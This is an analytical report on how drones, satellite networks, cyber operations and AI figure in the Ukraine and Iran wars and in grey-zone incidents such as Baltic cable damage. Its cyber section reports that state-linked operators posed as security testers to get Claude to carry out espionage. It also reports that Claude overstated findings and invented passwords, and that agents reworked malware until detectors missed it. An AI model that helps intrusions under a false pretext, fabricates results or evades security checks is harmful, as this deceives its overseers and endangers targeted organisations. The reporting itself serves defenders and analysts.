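In December 2025 the SBU said that a new underwater drone, the Sub Sea Baby, had crippled a Russian submarine in Novorossiysk. Russia denied any damage, and satellite images showed a damaged quay but did not establish the submarine's condition. The SBU did not explain how the drone found its target. It could have gone to a programmed berth, received commands through an antenna near the surface, or recognised the submarine with its sensors. Software would have chosen the target only in the last case.

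The US Navy's Cold War CAPTOR mine listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one, without an operator's command. Large areas of deep water hold few civilian vessels that could be mistaken for a submarine, but harbours are more crowded. If a ferry moves into the berth that a submerged drone is targeting, operators cannot call the drone back without a communications link.

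## What does AI change in space and cyber operations?

Satellites supply much of the communications, positioning and imagery that drones, boats and headquarters depend on. So far, AI plays a modest role in satellite operations, mostly sorting images, scheduling and tracking. AI has changed cyber operations more. Since 2025, AI and security companies have documented spying campaigns in which AI agents did much of the hands-on work, though no published case shows such an agent affecting a battle.

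### What satellites provide

Imaging satellites photograph the ground or map it with radar. Other satellites detect the heat of missile launches, including those of nuclear missiles. A satellite in low orbit stays over any one place for only minutes at a time, so an army needs many satellites or a drone to follow a moving column.

Communications satellites carry signals beyond the horizon. The older kind sits 35,786 km above the equator, where it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. A signal takes about 0.24 seconds to go up and come down. A drone pilot using one sees a picture that is a quarter of a second old, and each command takes just as long to reach the drone. In that half-second, a drone at 100 km/h covers about 13 metres. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, uses satellites at roughly 500 km, which cuts this part of the delay to under a hundredth of a second.

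Navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS, broadcast their own position and the time from an atomic clock. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive. For a satellite at distance *d*, the measured delay *τ* satisfies

*cτ* = *d* + *cb*,

where *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error of the receiver's own cheap clock. The receiver has to solve for three coordinates and *b*, so it needs four satellites. An uncorrected clock error of a millionth of a second would put each distance out by 300 metres. Solving for *b* also gives the receiver very accurate time, which many radio networks use to stay synchronised.

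### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming covers a satellite signal with noise, while spoofing imitates the signal with false data. Jamming satellite navigation is fairly easy because the real signal is weak when it arrives. A GPS satellite is about 20,000 km away, and signal strength falls with the square of the distance. The signal from an equally powerful transmitter 20 km away would be a million times stronger.

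A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, so a drone can switch to visual navigation. A spoofed receiver reports a wrong position as if it were right. If false signals place a drone 5 km east of where it is, the autopilot will steer it 5 km too far west. Encrypted military signals are hard to imitate, but a strong jammer can still block reception of them. Jamming and spoofing also reach nearby airliners and merchant ships.

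### Where AI helps in orbit

Satellites can collect more images than they have time to send down. The European Space Agency's Phi-Sat-1, launched in 2020, carried an onboard model that discarded cloudy images. Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment, so filtering them out can save a lot of transmission time.

Scheduling is harder because even 20 requests for photographs can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so planning software searches for a good schedule without checking every order. In the 2000s, software on NASA's Earth Observing-1 could also spot an event such as a volcanic eruption and reschedule the satellite to look again. A military version could find a possible launcher in a wide image and request a close-up from the next satellite to pass.

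Radars and telescopes that track objects in orbit see each one only briefly, so software has to work out which known object each sighting belongs to. Among 40,000 objects there are about 800 million pairs that could in principle collide, though ordinary orbital calculations rule out most of them. Machine learning is more useful for flagging a satellite that departs from its usual pattern, for instance by moving towards another country's satellite. Analysts cannot tell from the manoeuvre alone whether the owner intends an inspection or an attack.

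### Why Starlink is hard to disable

Starlink has thousands of satellites, and each terminal on the ground switches between them every few minutes. Suppose a terminal normally has ten satellites in view and an enemy destroys half of the constellation at random. The chance that all ten are destroyed is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The network would be slower, but most terminals would still work, and the enemy would have used thousands of missiles.

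Many of the satellites pass data to each other by laser, so traffic can come down at a ground station far from the war. The terminals use narrow beams that follow the satellites, which makes jamming from the ground harder. SpaceX can also change how the network behaves by updating its software. A Pentagon official said in April 2022 that the company had defeated a Russian jamming attempt this way within about a day. Jamming may have improved since then. An officer has said that Russia can already jam Starlink in some areas, according to NV's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026).

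The shared software is also a weakness. In July 2025 a fault in it cut Starlink service worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander said the network was down along the entire front. The operator can also block terminals by account, location or speed.

### What drones lose without it

Russian units used Starlink too, until Ukraine and SpaceX moved to shut them out. In late February 2026, the Institute for the Study of War's daily assessment reported that the loss was disrupting Russian drone operations across the front (ISW, 2026). Russian forces were still struggling to adapt in June, according to the institute, as reported in 24 Канал's *Втрата Starlink для росіян грає на користь України* (2026). Continued Ukrainian strikes contributed to their difficulties, so the effect of losing Starlink is hard to isolate.

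On 14 October 2026, Ukraine's Starshield connections, which use the military version of Starlink, began dropping at speeds above 160 km/h. At that speed an interceptor drone can't catch even a propeller-driven Shahed from behind. According to NV, the institute estimates that the share of jet-powered drones Ukraine intercepted fell from 77% to about 74% between 14 and 24 October, which means about two more out of 70 would have got through.

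That drop is small, given that the fault was in what the institute considers the most effective defence against these drones. Ukraine also uses F-16 fighters and gun turrets, which may have made up some of the difference at a higher cost. The 77% is well above the 55% reported for September. Either the defences improved quickly or the two figures measure different things.

President Zelensky said on 24 October that normal speeds had returned, but PBS News' *Zelenskyy says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses ahead of winter* (2026) reports that he complained of restrictions again on 15 November. Ukraine said all missions were failing after three days of disruption, while SpaceX denied changing anything, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Says 100% of Missions Are Failing Under Starshield Restrictions*. The institute's assessment of 28 November is less extreme, describing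 higher drone losses, cancelled missions and trouble intercepting Russian drones, 24 Канал reports. The two sides still disagreed in December about who had imposed the limit (Vivdych, 2026, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*).

### The Viasat attack

In the best-known attack on a satellite network, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. This happened on 24 February 2022, the morning of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the satellite itself was unaffected. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two overlapping attacks.

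At about 03:02 UTC, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, making it hard for other modems to stay online. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off within 45 minutes and did not come back. The attackers had entered the network's management system on the ground and sent the modems commands that overwrote data they needed to connect. Engineers largely stabilised the network within hours. A factory reset could repair a modem, but many customers needed a new one, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March.

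Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. The outage also affected 5,800 German wind turbines. The Record lists them as malfunctioning, but their manufacturer, Enercon, said at the time that they kept generating power and had lost only remote monitoring.

The effect on Ukraine's forces is less clear. American and EU officials cited by The Record said the attack was meant to degrade government and military communications. Viasat says the government users it managed directly were unaffected, but Ukrainian forces also used the ordinary service. A Reuters headline listed in *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), quotes a Ukrainian official on a "huge loss in communications". That official, Victor Zhora, later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the military had relied mainly on land lines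 and used satellite links as a backup. So although the attack succeeded technically, its military effect was probably limited.

Viasat did not name an attacker in its account. In May 2022 the EU, Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia, citing unpublished intelligence. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne had separately found malware that probably wiped the modems. They noted, with medium confidence, similarities to older malware that American authorities had tied to Russian military intelligence. The political attribution is strong because many governments agreed on it, but outsiders can check only part of the evidence.

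None of these accounts mentions AI. A skilled team could already disrupt a satellite service in several countries without it.

### What an AI agent does on a network

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. In reconnaissance, it can list an organisation's exposed computers and read thousands of public documents about its staff and suppliers. To find flaws in software, it can read the code, guess where a mistake might be and test the guess on a copy.

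Defenders can use agents for the same work, and also to sort alarms and draft repairs. AI is better suited to searching for flaws than to identifying military targets, because a test quickly shows whether a suspected flaw is real.

### Campaigns linked to states

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a group it called GTG-1002, which it considered Chinese state-sponsored (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The operators posed as security testers to get Anthropic's Claude model to work for them. Anthropic's next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006. Other companies have since reported agents built mainly on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) and *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central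 Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarise two such cases.

| Group | Suspected link | Known reach | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | China, according to Anthropic | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
| GTG-20006 | Russia; Anthropic's findings fit public reporting that ties it to the group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Mainly adjusted the automated workflows |
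| Vapor Panda | China, according to the security company CrowdStrike | More than 200 targets in 11 days, activity confirmed inside nine | Stepped in at decision points |
| Silent Lynx | Kazakhstan, with medium confidence; no established link to its government | Tajikistan's railway and official document system, and an Uzbek government server | Sent the agent instructions, including by phone |

Vapor Panda's campaign is the clearest evidence of the scale at which AI agents can operate. It targeted about 18 organisations a day, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. In a single intrusion, its planning agents processed roughly 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, though agents often reread the same material. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside at most 4.5% of the targets, but some intrusions may have gone unnoticed.

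People still made the important choices in these cases. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports an attack on French media, entertainment and education websites that involved no human at any stage. Google did not name a state, so the case is evidence of what the technology can do rather than of what governments are doing. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December the FBI warned of hackers using AI agents in attacks on governments, police and critical infrastructure.

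### Did AI do 80 to 90% of the work?

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of GTG-1002's tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of requests. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The person accounted for about 1% to 14% of the total time, which broadly fits the estimate.

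The ten minutes mattered more than their length suggests, however, because they included the decision to break in. The examples also leave out the work of building the system that directed Claude, which may have taken skilled people weeks. Some of Claude's work was worthless. It overstated findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, so people had to check the results.

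Security specialists were sceptical for other reasons. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the figure and wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The Stack quotes a consultant who complained that the report gave defenders no technical traces to search for. Other critics pointed to the low success rate.

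The exact percentage remains unverified and comes from the company that sells the model. The broader claim that agents can carry out much of an intrusion has become more credible, with evidence from two companies that were not reporting on their own products. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of an agent at work, and the security company CloudSEK found records of another on a server that Silent Lynx had left exposed.

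### Attackers and defenders

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) cites the security company VulnCheck's count of 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

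VulnCheck says attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, which is 1,400 out of every 100,000. If the share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. Other counts show slower growth. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, uses the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks, while Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports figures from Google's researchers.

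| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 48,150 in 2025 | 97,664 by 14 November | About 2.3 times |
| Additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws | A year earlier | Up 37% | About 1.4 times |
| Exploited flaws, Google's count | 127 in 2025 | 141 from January to August | About 1.7 times |
| Exploited flaws unknown to the vendor, Google's count | 8 a month in 2025 | 11 a month early in the year, 22 in August | About 1.4 to 2.8 times |

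All the counts of exploited flaws are rising, but most are rising more slowly than the number of recorded flaws. The counts also lag, because attackers may exploit a flaw months after its publication. A VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). In an extreme example, Microsoft's October release fixed 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had already exploited one.

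Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. The Google researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to turn published fixes into attacks quickly, rather than to find new flaws. If an organisation needs 20 days to install a fix and attackers need 15 days to exploit the flaw, the organisation is exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the exposure grows to 18 days. A cloud company that updates its servers overnight may gain from AI overall, while a navy that has to test every change before installing it on a ship may lose.

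Speed also causes problems for attackers. After two flaws in the web language PHP were fixed on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work. Otto adds that fully automated tools leave conspicuous traces, which help defenders notice them. However, AI may also make it easier for attackers to avoid detection. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products recognised their malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden onto defenders, "at least in theory".

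### Spying and effects in battle

The state-linked campaigns described here mainly stole information. Anthropic reports that GTG-20006 copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also reports that the group took the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days analysing it. Russia could use that knowledge to improve its own drones or find weaknesses in Ukraine's. No published evidence connects the theft to a later loss at the front.

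Silent Lynx came closer to physical infrastructure. Antoniuk reports that it had access to Tajikistan's railway network for weeks and that its AI agent could run some potentially destructive commands without human approval. The reported result was again the theft of data, including thousands of documents that had passed through the Defence Ministry.

Cyber sabotage in support of an attack is harder than spying in ways that AI only partly addresses. Sabotage has to take effect when the troops move, and the enemy may repair the damage within days, whereas a spy can collect documents whenever access works. An AI agent that leaves conspicuous traces may lose its access before the troops move. False results also matter more in sabotage, because a commander who wrongly believes that the enemy's radios are down may order an assault, whereas a spy who receives an invented password loses only a few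 minutes.

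## How much has AI changed results on the battlefield?

Drones have greatly changed the fighting in Ukraine, and most of them depend on networks. AI has probably contributed less so far, mainly by guiding drones through jamming and helping staff find targets faster. There is too little public evidence to reliably quantify AI's contribution.

### Separating drones, networks and AI

People often cite the damage drones do as proof that AI matters. But a pilot can hit a lorry with a drone on a fibre-optic cable that has no AI on board and no radio link. Each claim needs its own comparison:

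| Claim | Evidence it needs | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drones matter | Losses and ground taken, compared with what the same money would have achieved in shells or missiles | Casualty counts by weapon |
| Networks matter | Results of similar units with and without a working link | Disruption to Russian units that lost Starlink in February 2026 |
| AI matters | Results of the same drones and crews with the software on and off | Interview estimates of hit rates |

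An army could test guidance software by giving it to a random half of a group of similar crews and comparing the two halves' hits per drone launched. No such trial appears to be public. Even a much higher hit rate would not prove that AI had changed the course of the war, because the enemy can respond by dispersing, hiding or waiting for fog.

### What the casualty estimates measure

The most useful estimate comes from Ukraine, whose defence ministry explains how it counts. Rushton (2026) reports in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* that, by Ukrainian figures, 46,230 Russian soldiers were killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, 32,739 of them (about 71%) by drones. The ministry says the Delta software holds a video of each drone casualty and that Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation cluster, verifies it.

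Other estimates are similar or higher. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports that a Latvian intelligence service put the share of casualties caused by drones at 70 to 80% on both sides. The Australian Army Research Centre gives about 80%, and Euromaidan Press gives up to 90% of Russian casualties.

The Ukrainian method probably overstates the share of casualties caused by drones. Drones film their own attacks, unlike mines, and a soldier already wounded by a shell when a drone arrives may be counted as a drone casualty. Units also have a reason to overcount because they earn points for verified hits. However, a soldier hit by artillery is counted as an artillery casualty even if a drone found the target.

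None of these figures measures AI's contribution, since most of the drones have a human pilot. Suppose drones cause a share *D* of all casualties, drones with guidance software cause a share *s* of those, and the software multiplies the hit rate by *r*. The software's share of all casualties is then

*Ds*(1 − 1/*r*).

With *D* at 70%, the result is 3.5% if *s* is 10% and *r* is 2, and about 26% if *s* is 50% and *r* is 4. The published totals are consistent with either result because *s* can't be worked out from them. The formula also assumes that crews without the software would not have launched extra drones or switched to cable.

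Recent growth in strikes also does not establish how much AI has changed results. The Kyiv Independent reports that successful Ukrainian drone strikes rose from 105,800 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. In the first half of the year, Ukraine also awarded drone contracts worth $7.5 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Greater use of drones could explain most of the increase in strikes, even if the software did not improve.

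### Revolution or continuity

A revolution in military affairs is a change in technology that makes armies fight and organise differently, and leaves those that don't adapt unable to compete. Zagorodnyuk (2026) argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that Ukraine's war meets this standard. Zagorodnyuk excludes railways and the telegraph because they transformed supply and command but left battlefield doctrine largely unchanged.

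Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues that precision weapons are no longer necessarily scarce or expensive. Western armies have relied on small numbers of costly ones since the 1990s, but Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, most of them small. He also argues that control of the air now varies with altitude. An air force can keep enemy jets away and still be unable to stop drones flying at 100 metres, and those drones make it hard for troops to gather and advance.

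Drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80% of enemy casualties, according to Zagorodnyuk. Per person, they cause at least 16 times as many casualties as the rest of the forces. This comparison overstates the drone units' relative effectiveness, because the other forces include medics, drivers and the infantry whose positions force Russian soldiers to cross open ground. Zagorodnyuk describes the role of autonomy as growing but uneven, so the argument is based mostly on drones and networks.

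Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, made the opposite case in Military Times (2023). By then, Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half. Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943 and 122% in 1944, yet few people called the tank obsolete. Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, helped by drones finding its targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds. The rate was about two in the First World War and three in the Second, which suggests a gradual rise.

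Biddle argues that armies adapt to a new weapon by jamming it if it is guided, spreading out, digging in and hiding, so it achieves much less in war than it could against troops in the open.

The artillery calculation assumed that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties, which is no longer true. The same method can be applied to drones. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones in a month of mid-2026 and that Ukraine launched 50% more, or roughly 450,000. The Ukrainian ministry's count implies about 32,000 drone casualties a month, or about seven per hundred drones, which is close to Biddle's figure for shells. The inputs are wartime estimates, and many of the drones attacked vehicles or buildings, but drones do not look dramatically deadlier per munition than shells. Their advantage comes more from their numbers and their ability to follow a moving target.

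Biddle's argument about tanks fits recent evidence less well. A Ukrainian military spokesperson said in September 2026 that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults, because drones can attack them up to 20 km from the front. Loss rates don't reflect this change, since tanks that stay hidden survive. An army that can rarely use tanks to attack has lost much of their value, though Biddle could reply that hiding them is exactly the kind of adaptation the theory predicts.

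The record on adaptation supports Biddle more clearly. In 2025 Russia replaced many massed assaults with infiltration by small groups. According to Euromaidan Press, Russian casualties fell from 430,000 in 2024 to 418,000 in 2025, while Russia took 31 to 34% more territory. Casualties per square kilometre therefore fell by about a quarter. The Institute for the Study of War assessed in August 2025 that Russian drone strikes on supply roads were also enabling rapid advances near Pokrovsk.

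Ukraine then learned to counter infiltration, and Russia's advance largely stalled in 2026. In April Russia lost more territory than it gained for the first time since 2024, as The Bulwark's *Ukraine’s Secret Weapon* reports. Russia's monthly losses reached their highest level of the war in October, according to Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in December that Ukrainian losses had fallen by 25% in four months, even though his forces were attacking on two fronts (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*). Drones, ground robots and better tactics could all have contributed.

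Cover and concealment still work against drones. On 13 November 2026, Russian troops attacked in fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. The attack should have exposed more soldiers than usual, but the Ukrainian drone forces' daily count of Russian troops hit fell 36%, from 688 to 437 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

Poor tactics may explain part of the stalemate. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, warn against blaming technology alone, and cite a historian's remark that the age of cavalry was really an age of bad infantry. But RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* describes a problem that good training would not solve. An attack needs engineering vehicles to clear obstacles, and long-range weapons can destroy these vehicles before they reach the front line.

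Small drones have changed how soldiers move, attack and get supplies, which is a bigger change than Biddle allowed for in 2023. They have not given either side a lasting way to break through, and the Latvian service thinks they make a strategic breakthrough less likely.

### Did more targets bring success in Iran?

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, and Maven sped up the work. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, concludes that this neither led to strategic success nor changed how the United States fights. It compares the target count with the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam, which was also a poor measure of progress.

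The White House said in April that the operation had crushed the Iranian threat. A Hoover Institution analysis offers some support for the narrower claim that American airpower significantly degraded Iran's arsenal. But a government can lose many missiles without giving up its political aims. The defence analyst Scharre (2026) adds that cheap drones and AI help weaker states hit back, so the United States no longer has its usual technological lead.

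The war in Iran shows that an air force can process targets much faster without getting the political result it wants. AI may still have helped destroy launchers that would otherwise have fired.

### Eight barriers to adoption

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight kinds of obstacle to the American military's use of AI, using autonomous drones as the main case. The study draws on interviews and Steckler's own service.

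| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, though some units left the drones behind when they deployed |
| Bureaucracy | One office managed the Switchblade drone's airframe and another managed its munition |
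| Politics | Congressional committees repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone |
| Industry | A manufacturer said that building drones in the United States costs 100 times more, because weapons there cannot use Chinese parts |
| Testing | The Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 |
| Integration | During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship captain delayed an AI software update, unsure about using it in combat |
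| Human oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Most of these obstacles would slow any new weapon. Software for headquarters avoids several of them, which helps explain why Maven spread faster than autonomous drones. Steckler expects a total war with an equally strong opponent to reduce most of the obstacles. Some technical, industrial and integration problems would persist however urgent the need, and the changes might come too late because expanding factories and training takes time.

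Steckler wants to keep some of the delays. Testing and human approval can prevent deaths, but the Pentagon decided in May 2025 to cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74%. Ukraine has reduced approval times for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Such fast approval is easier to justify for a cheap drone with a pilot, which a unit can stop using, than for a weapon that picks its own targets.

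### Replicator and its successors

The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023 to counter China with expendable autonomous systems, and aimed to deliver "multiple thousands" of them within 18 to 24 months. It had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline, according to Steckler, though the exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Most of those delivered were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000.

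According to reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, summarised by Responsible Statecraft, some of the systems the Pentagon selected for Replicator were unfinished or only concepts at the time. The Pentagon also struggled to obtain software that could command large numbers of different drones, so the programme fell short on networking and autonomy as well as on quantity. Supporters say that Replicator still changed how the Pentagon buys such systems.

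In late 2025 the Pentagon moved the programme to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025) reports that the group turned to larger attack drones with longer range. The White House requested $54.6 billion for the group in fiscal year 2027, compared with $225.9 million the year before, according to PureSource News. About $53 billion of the request depended on a separate budget bill, so it is a poor guide to actual spending. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command.

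A smaller American project moved faster. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone it had reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using LUCAS in combat less than a year later.

### How four countries differ

| Country | Money | Production or use | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1 trillion for defence in 2026 | Hundreds of Replicator systems by August 2025; the Army wants millions of drones within two to three years | An "AI-first" force, ordered from the top |
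| China | Official defence budget of about 1.8 trillion yuan ($250 billion) in 2025, with no separate figure for AI | Over 80% of the world's commercial drone market | "Intelligentised" warfare |
| Russia | No comparable figure for drones | About 55,000 one-way attack drones launched in 2025 | The state chooses designs and scales them up |
| Ukraine | $7.5 billion in drone contracts in half a year | 4 million drones in 2025 | Hundreds of firms work directly with front-line units |

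These figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the four countries, but they show that money alone is a poor predictor of output. The request for DAWG was more than three times what Ukraine would spend on drone contracts in a year at its early-2026 rate. Ukraine has cheaper labour and access to Chinese parts, and unlike the United States, it is fighting for its survival.

Russia's central control helps it mass-produce proven designs. It launched about five times as many one-way attack drones in 2025 as in 2024, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine*. Ukraine's model is better suited to trying many designs and dropping the failures, although its senior officers at first resisted both FPV and fibre-optic drones. The two sides also copy each other. Russia, for example, has followed Ukraine in creating a separate drone branch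 (Forces News, 2026).

China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentised warfare" for fighting in which AI supports sensing, command and uncrewed systems. In its 2022 report on China's military, the Pentagon described a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which Chinese forces would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in an opponent's network of sensors, headquarters and weapons, then strike them from several directions at once.

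Chinese planners also treat the enemy's AI as a target. Steckler cites a report that China trains soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and strike its data infrastructure. China's commercial drone factories could support a large military build-up, but its share of the commercial market does not show how many military drones it has. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to test its doctrine against.

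## How are drones and AI used in hostile acts short of war?

Drones enter NATO countries by accident or on purpose, ships damage undersea cables, and jammers disrupt civilian navigation. None of these acts requires AI, and some suspected sabotage turned out to be accidental. AI's role is clearer in propaganda, where it makes convincing fakes cheap to produce, and in defence, where it helps identify suspicious ships and guide interceptor drones.

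### Why states stay below open war

A state can gain from harming a stronger rival in a way it can plausibly deny. The rival has to find out what happened, who did it and whether a government ordered it, and the pressure to respond may fade while it investigates. The right response is also unclear. NATO members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but they might disagree about whether a foam drone in a Polish field is an armed attack. Using force could look excessive, but a diplomatic protest would do the offender little harm.

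These acts can also be cheap compared with the damage they do. On Christmas Day 2024, the anchor of the *Eagle S*, a tanker linked to Russia, cut the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia, putting it out of service for about six months. The cable's owners are claiming about €105 million from three of the ship's officers for repairs and lost income (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*).

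The same ambiguity makes it easy to blame a rival for an accident. Investigators may prove that a drone is Russian without proving that Russia sent it across the border on purpose. A court may find that a captain meant to damage a cable without learning who, if anyone, ordered it.

### Drones over NATO countries

About 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, during an attack on Ukraine, and Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down several. Many were Gerberas, cheap decoys made of foam and plywood, and the wreckage left little doubt that they were Russian. Poland took the number of drones as a sign that Russia had sent them deliberately. Russia said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. No public evidence shows that AI guided the drones, and drones of this kind can fly to preset coordinates without it.

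Two weeks later, drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for nearly four hours. Danish police suspected a "capable actor" but did not name one at the time. With no wreckage to examine, the case for blaming Russia was much weaker than in Poland.

The flights continued in 2026. Dumitrescu's *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace* (2026) reports that in August NATO ambassadors said Russia bore "full responsibility" for violations of Polish and Romanian airspace. Russia can bear full responsibility even if the drones strayed off course, because it chose to attack targets near the border. ABC News' *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says* (2026) describes another incursion on 23 November.

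A drone that enters a NATO country's airspace may not be Russian. On 27 November, one briefly entered Latvia from the east. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that Latvia launched an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying the intruder's origin. Russia's nearby Leningrad region had reported a Ukrainian drone attack around the same time, so a stray Ukrainian drone is a plausible explanation.

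### Undersea cables in the Baltic

Four ships that authorities seized over cable damage show how differently such cases can end:

| Ship | Suspected damage | Finding so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Eagle S*, December 2024 | Estlink 2 and four other cables | An appeals court said the anchor's first drop could be accidental but the crew's later conduct was not; no verdict on guilt by August 2026 |
| *Vezhen*, January 2025 | Data cable between Sweden and Latvia | The ship broke the cable, but by accident |
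| *Silver Dania*, January 2025 | The same cable | Cleared |
| *Fitburg*, December 2025 | Two data cables between Finland and Estonia | Deliberate, according to a district court; the captain plans to appeal |

The *Fitburg* case provides the best evidence of intent. In November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the cargo ship's Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and its Azerbaijani boatswain to two years and ten months. The court found that they had deliberately dragged an anchor chain and part of the anchor along the seabed for about 130 km, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026). Both men deny wrongdoing.

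The court examined whether the Fitburg's anchor had come loose by accident. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the locking mechanism worked and that the anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg. The chain then crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline over several hours. Perälä's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* (2026) reports that the court concluded the crew had lowered the anchor in Russian waters.

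None of this establishes who wanted the cables cut. *Приговор по делу Fitburg* (Савенко, 2026), an article on a Russian trade site, points out that the court's public statement contains no finding that the Russian state was involved. The captain's nationality and the port of departure do not prove state involvement either.

The Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Prosecutor revokes decision on seized ship* attributes the *Vezhen* incident to weather, poor equipment and poor seamanship. Investigators had the ship's black box and footage of the events, according to gCaptain's *French Frigate Docks in Sweden as $5 Billion Defense Deal Heats Up*. Bunbury Herald's *Sweden says ship broke Baltic Sea cable by accident* reports that the *Silver Dania* had an all-Russian crew, which may have looked suspicious but proved nothing.

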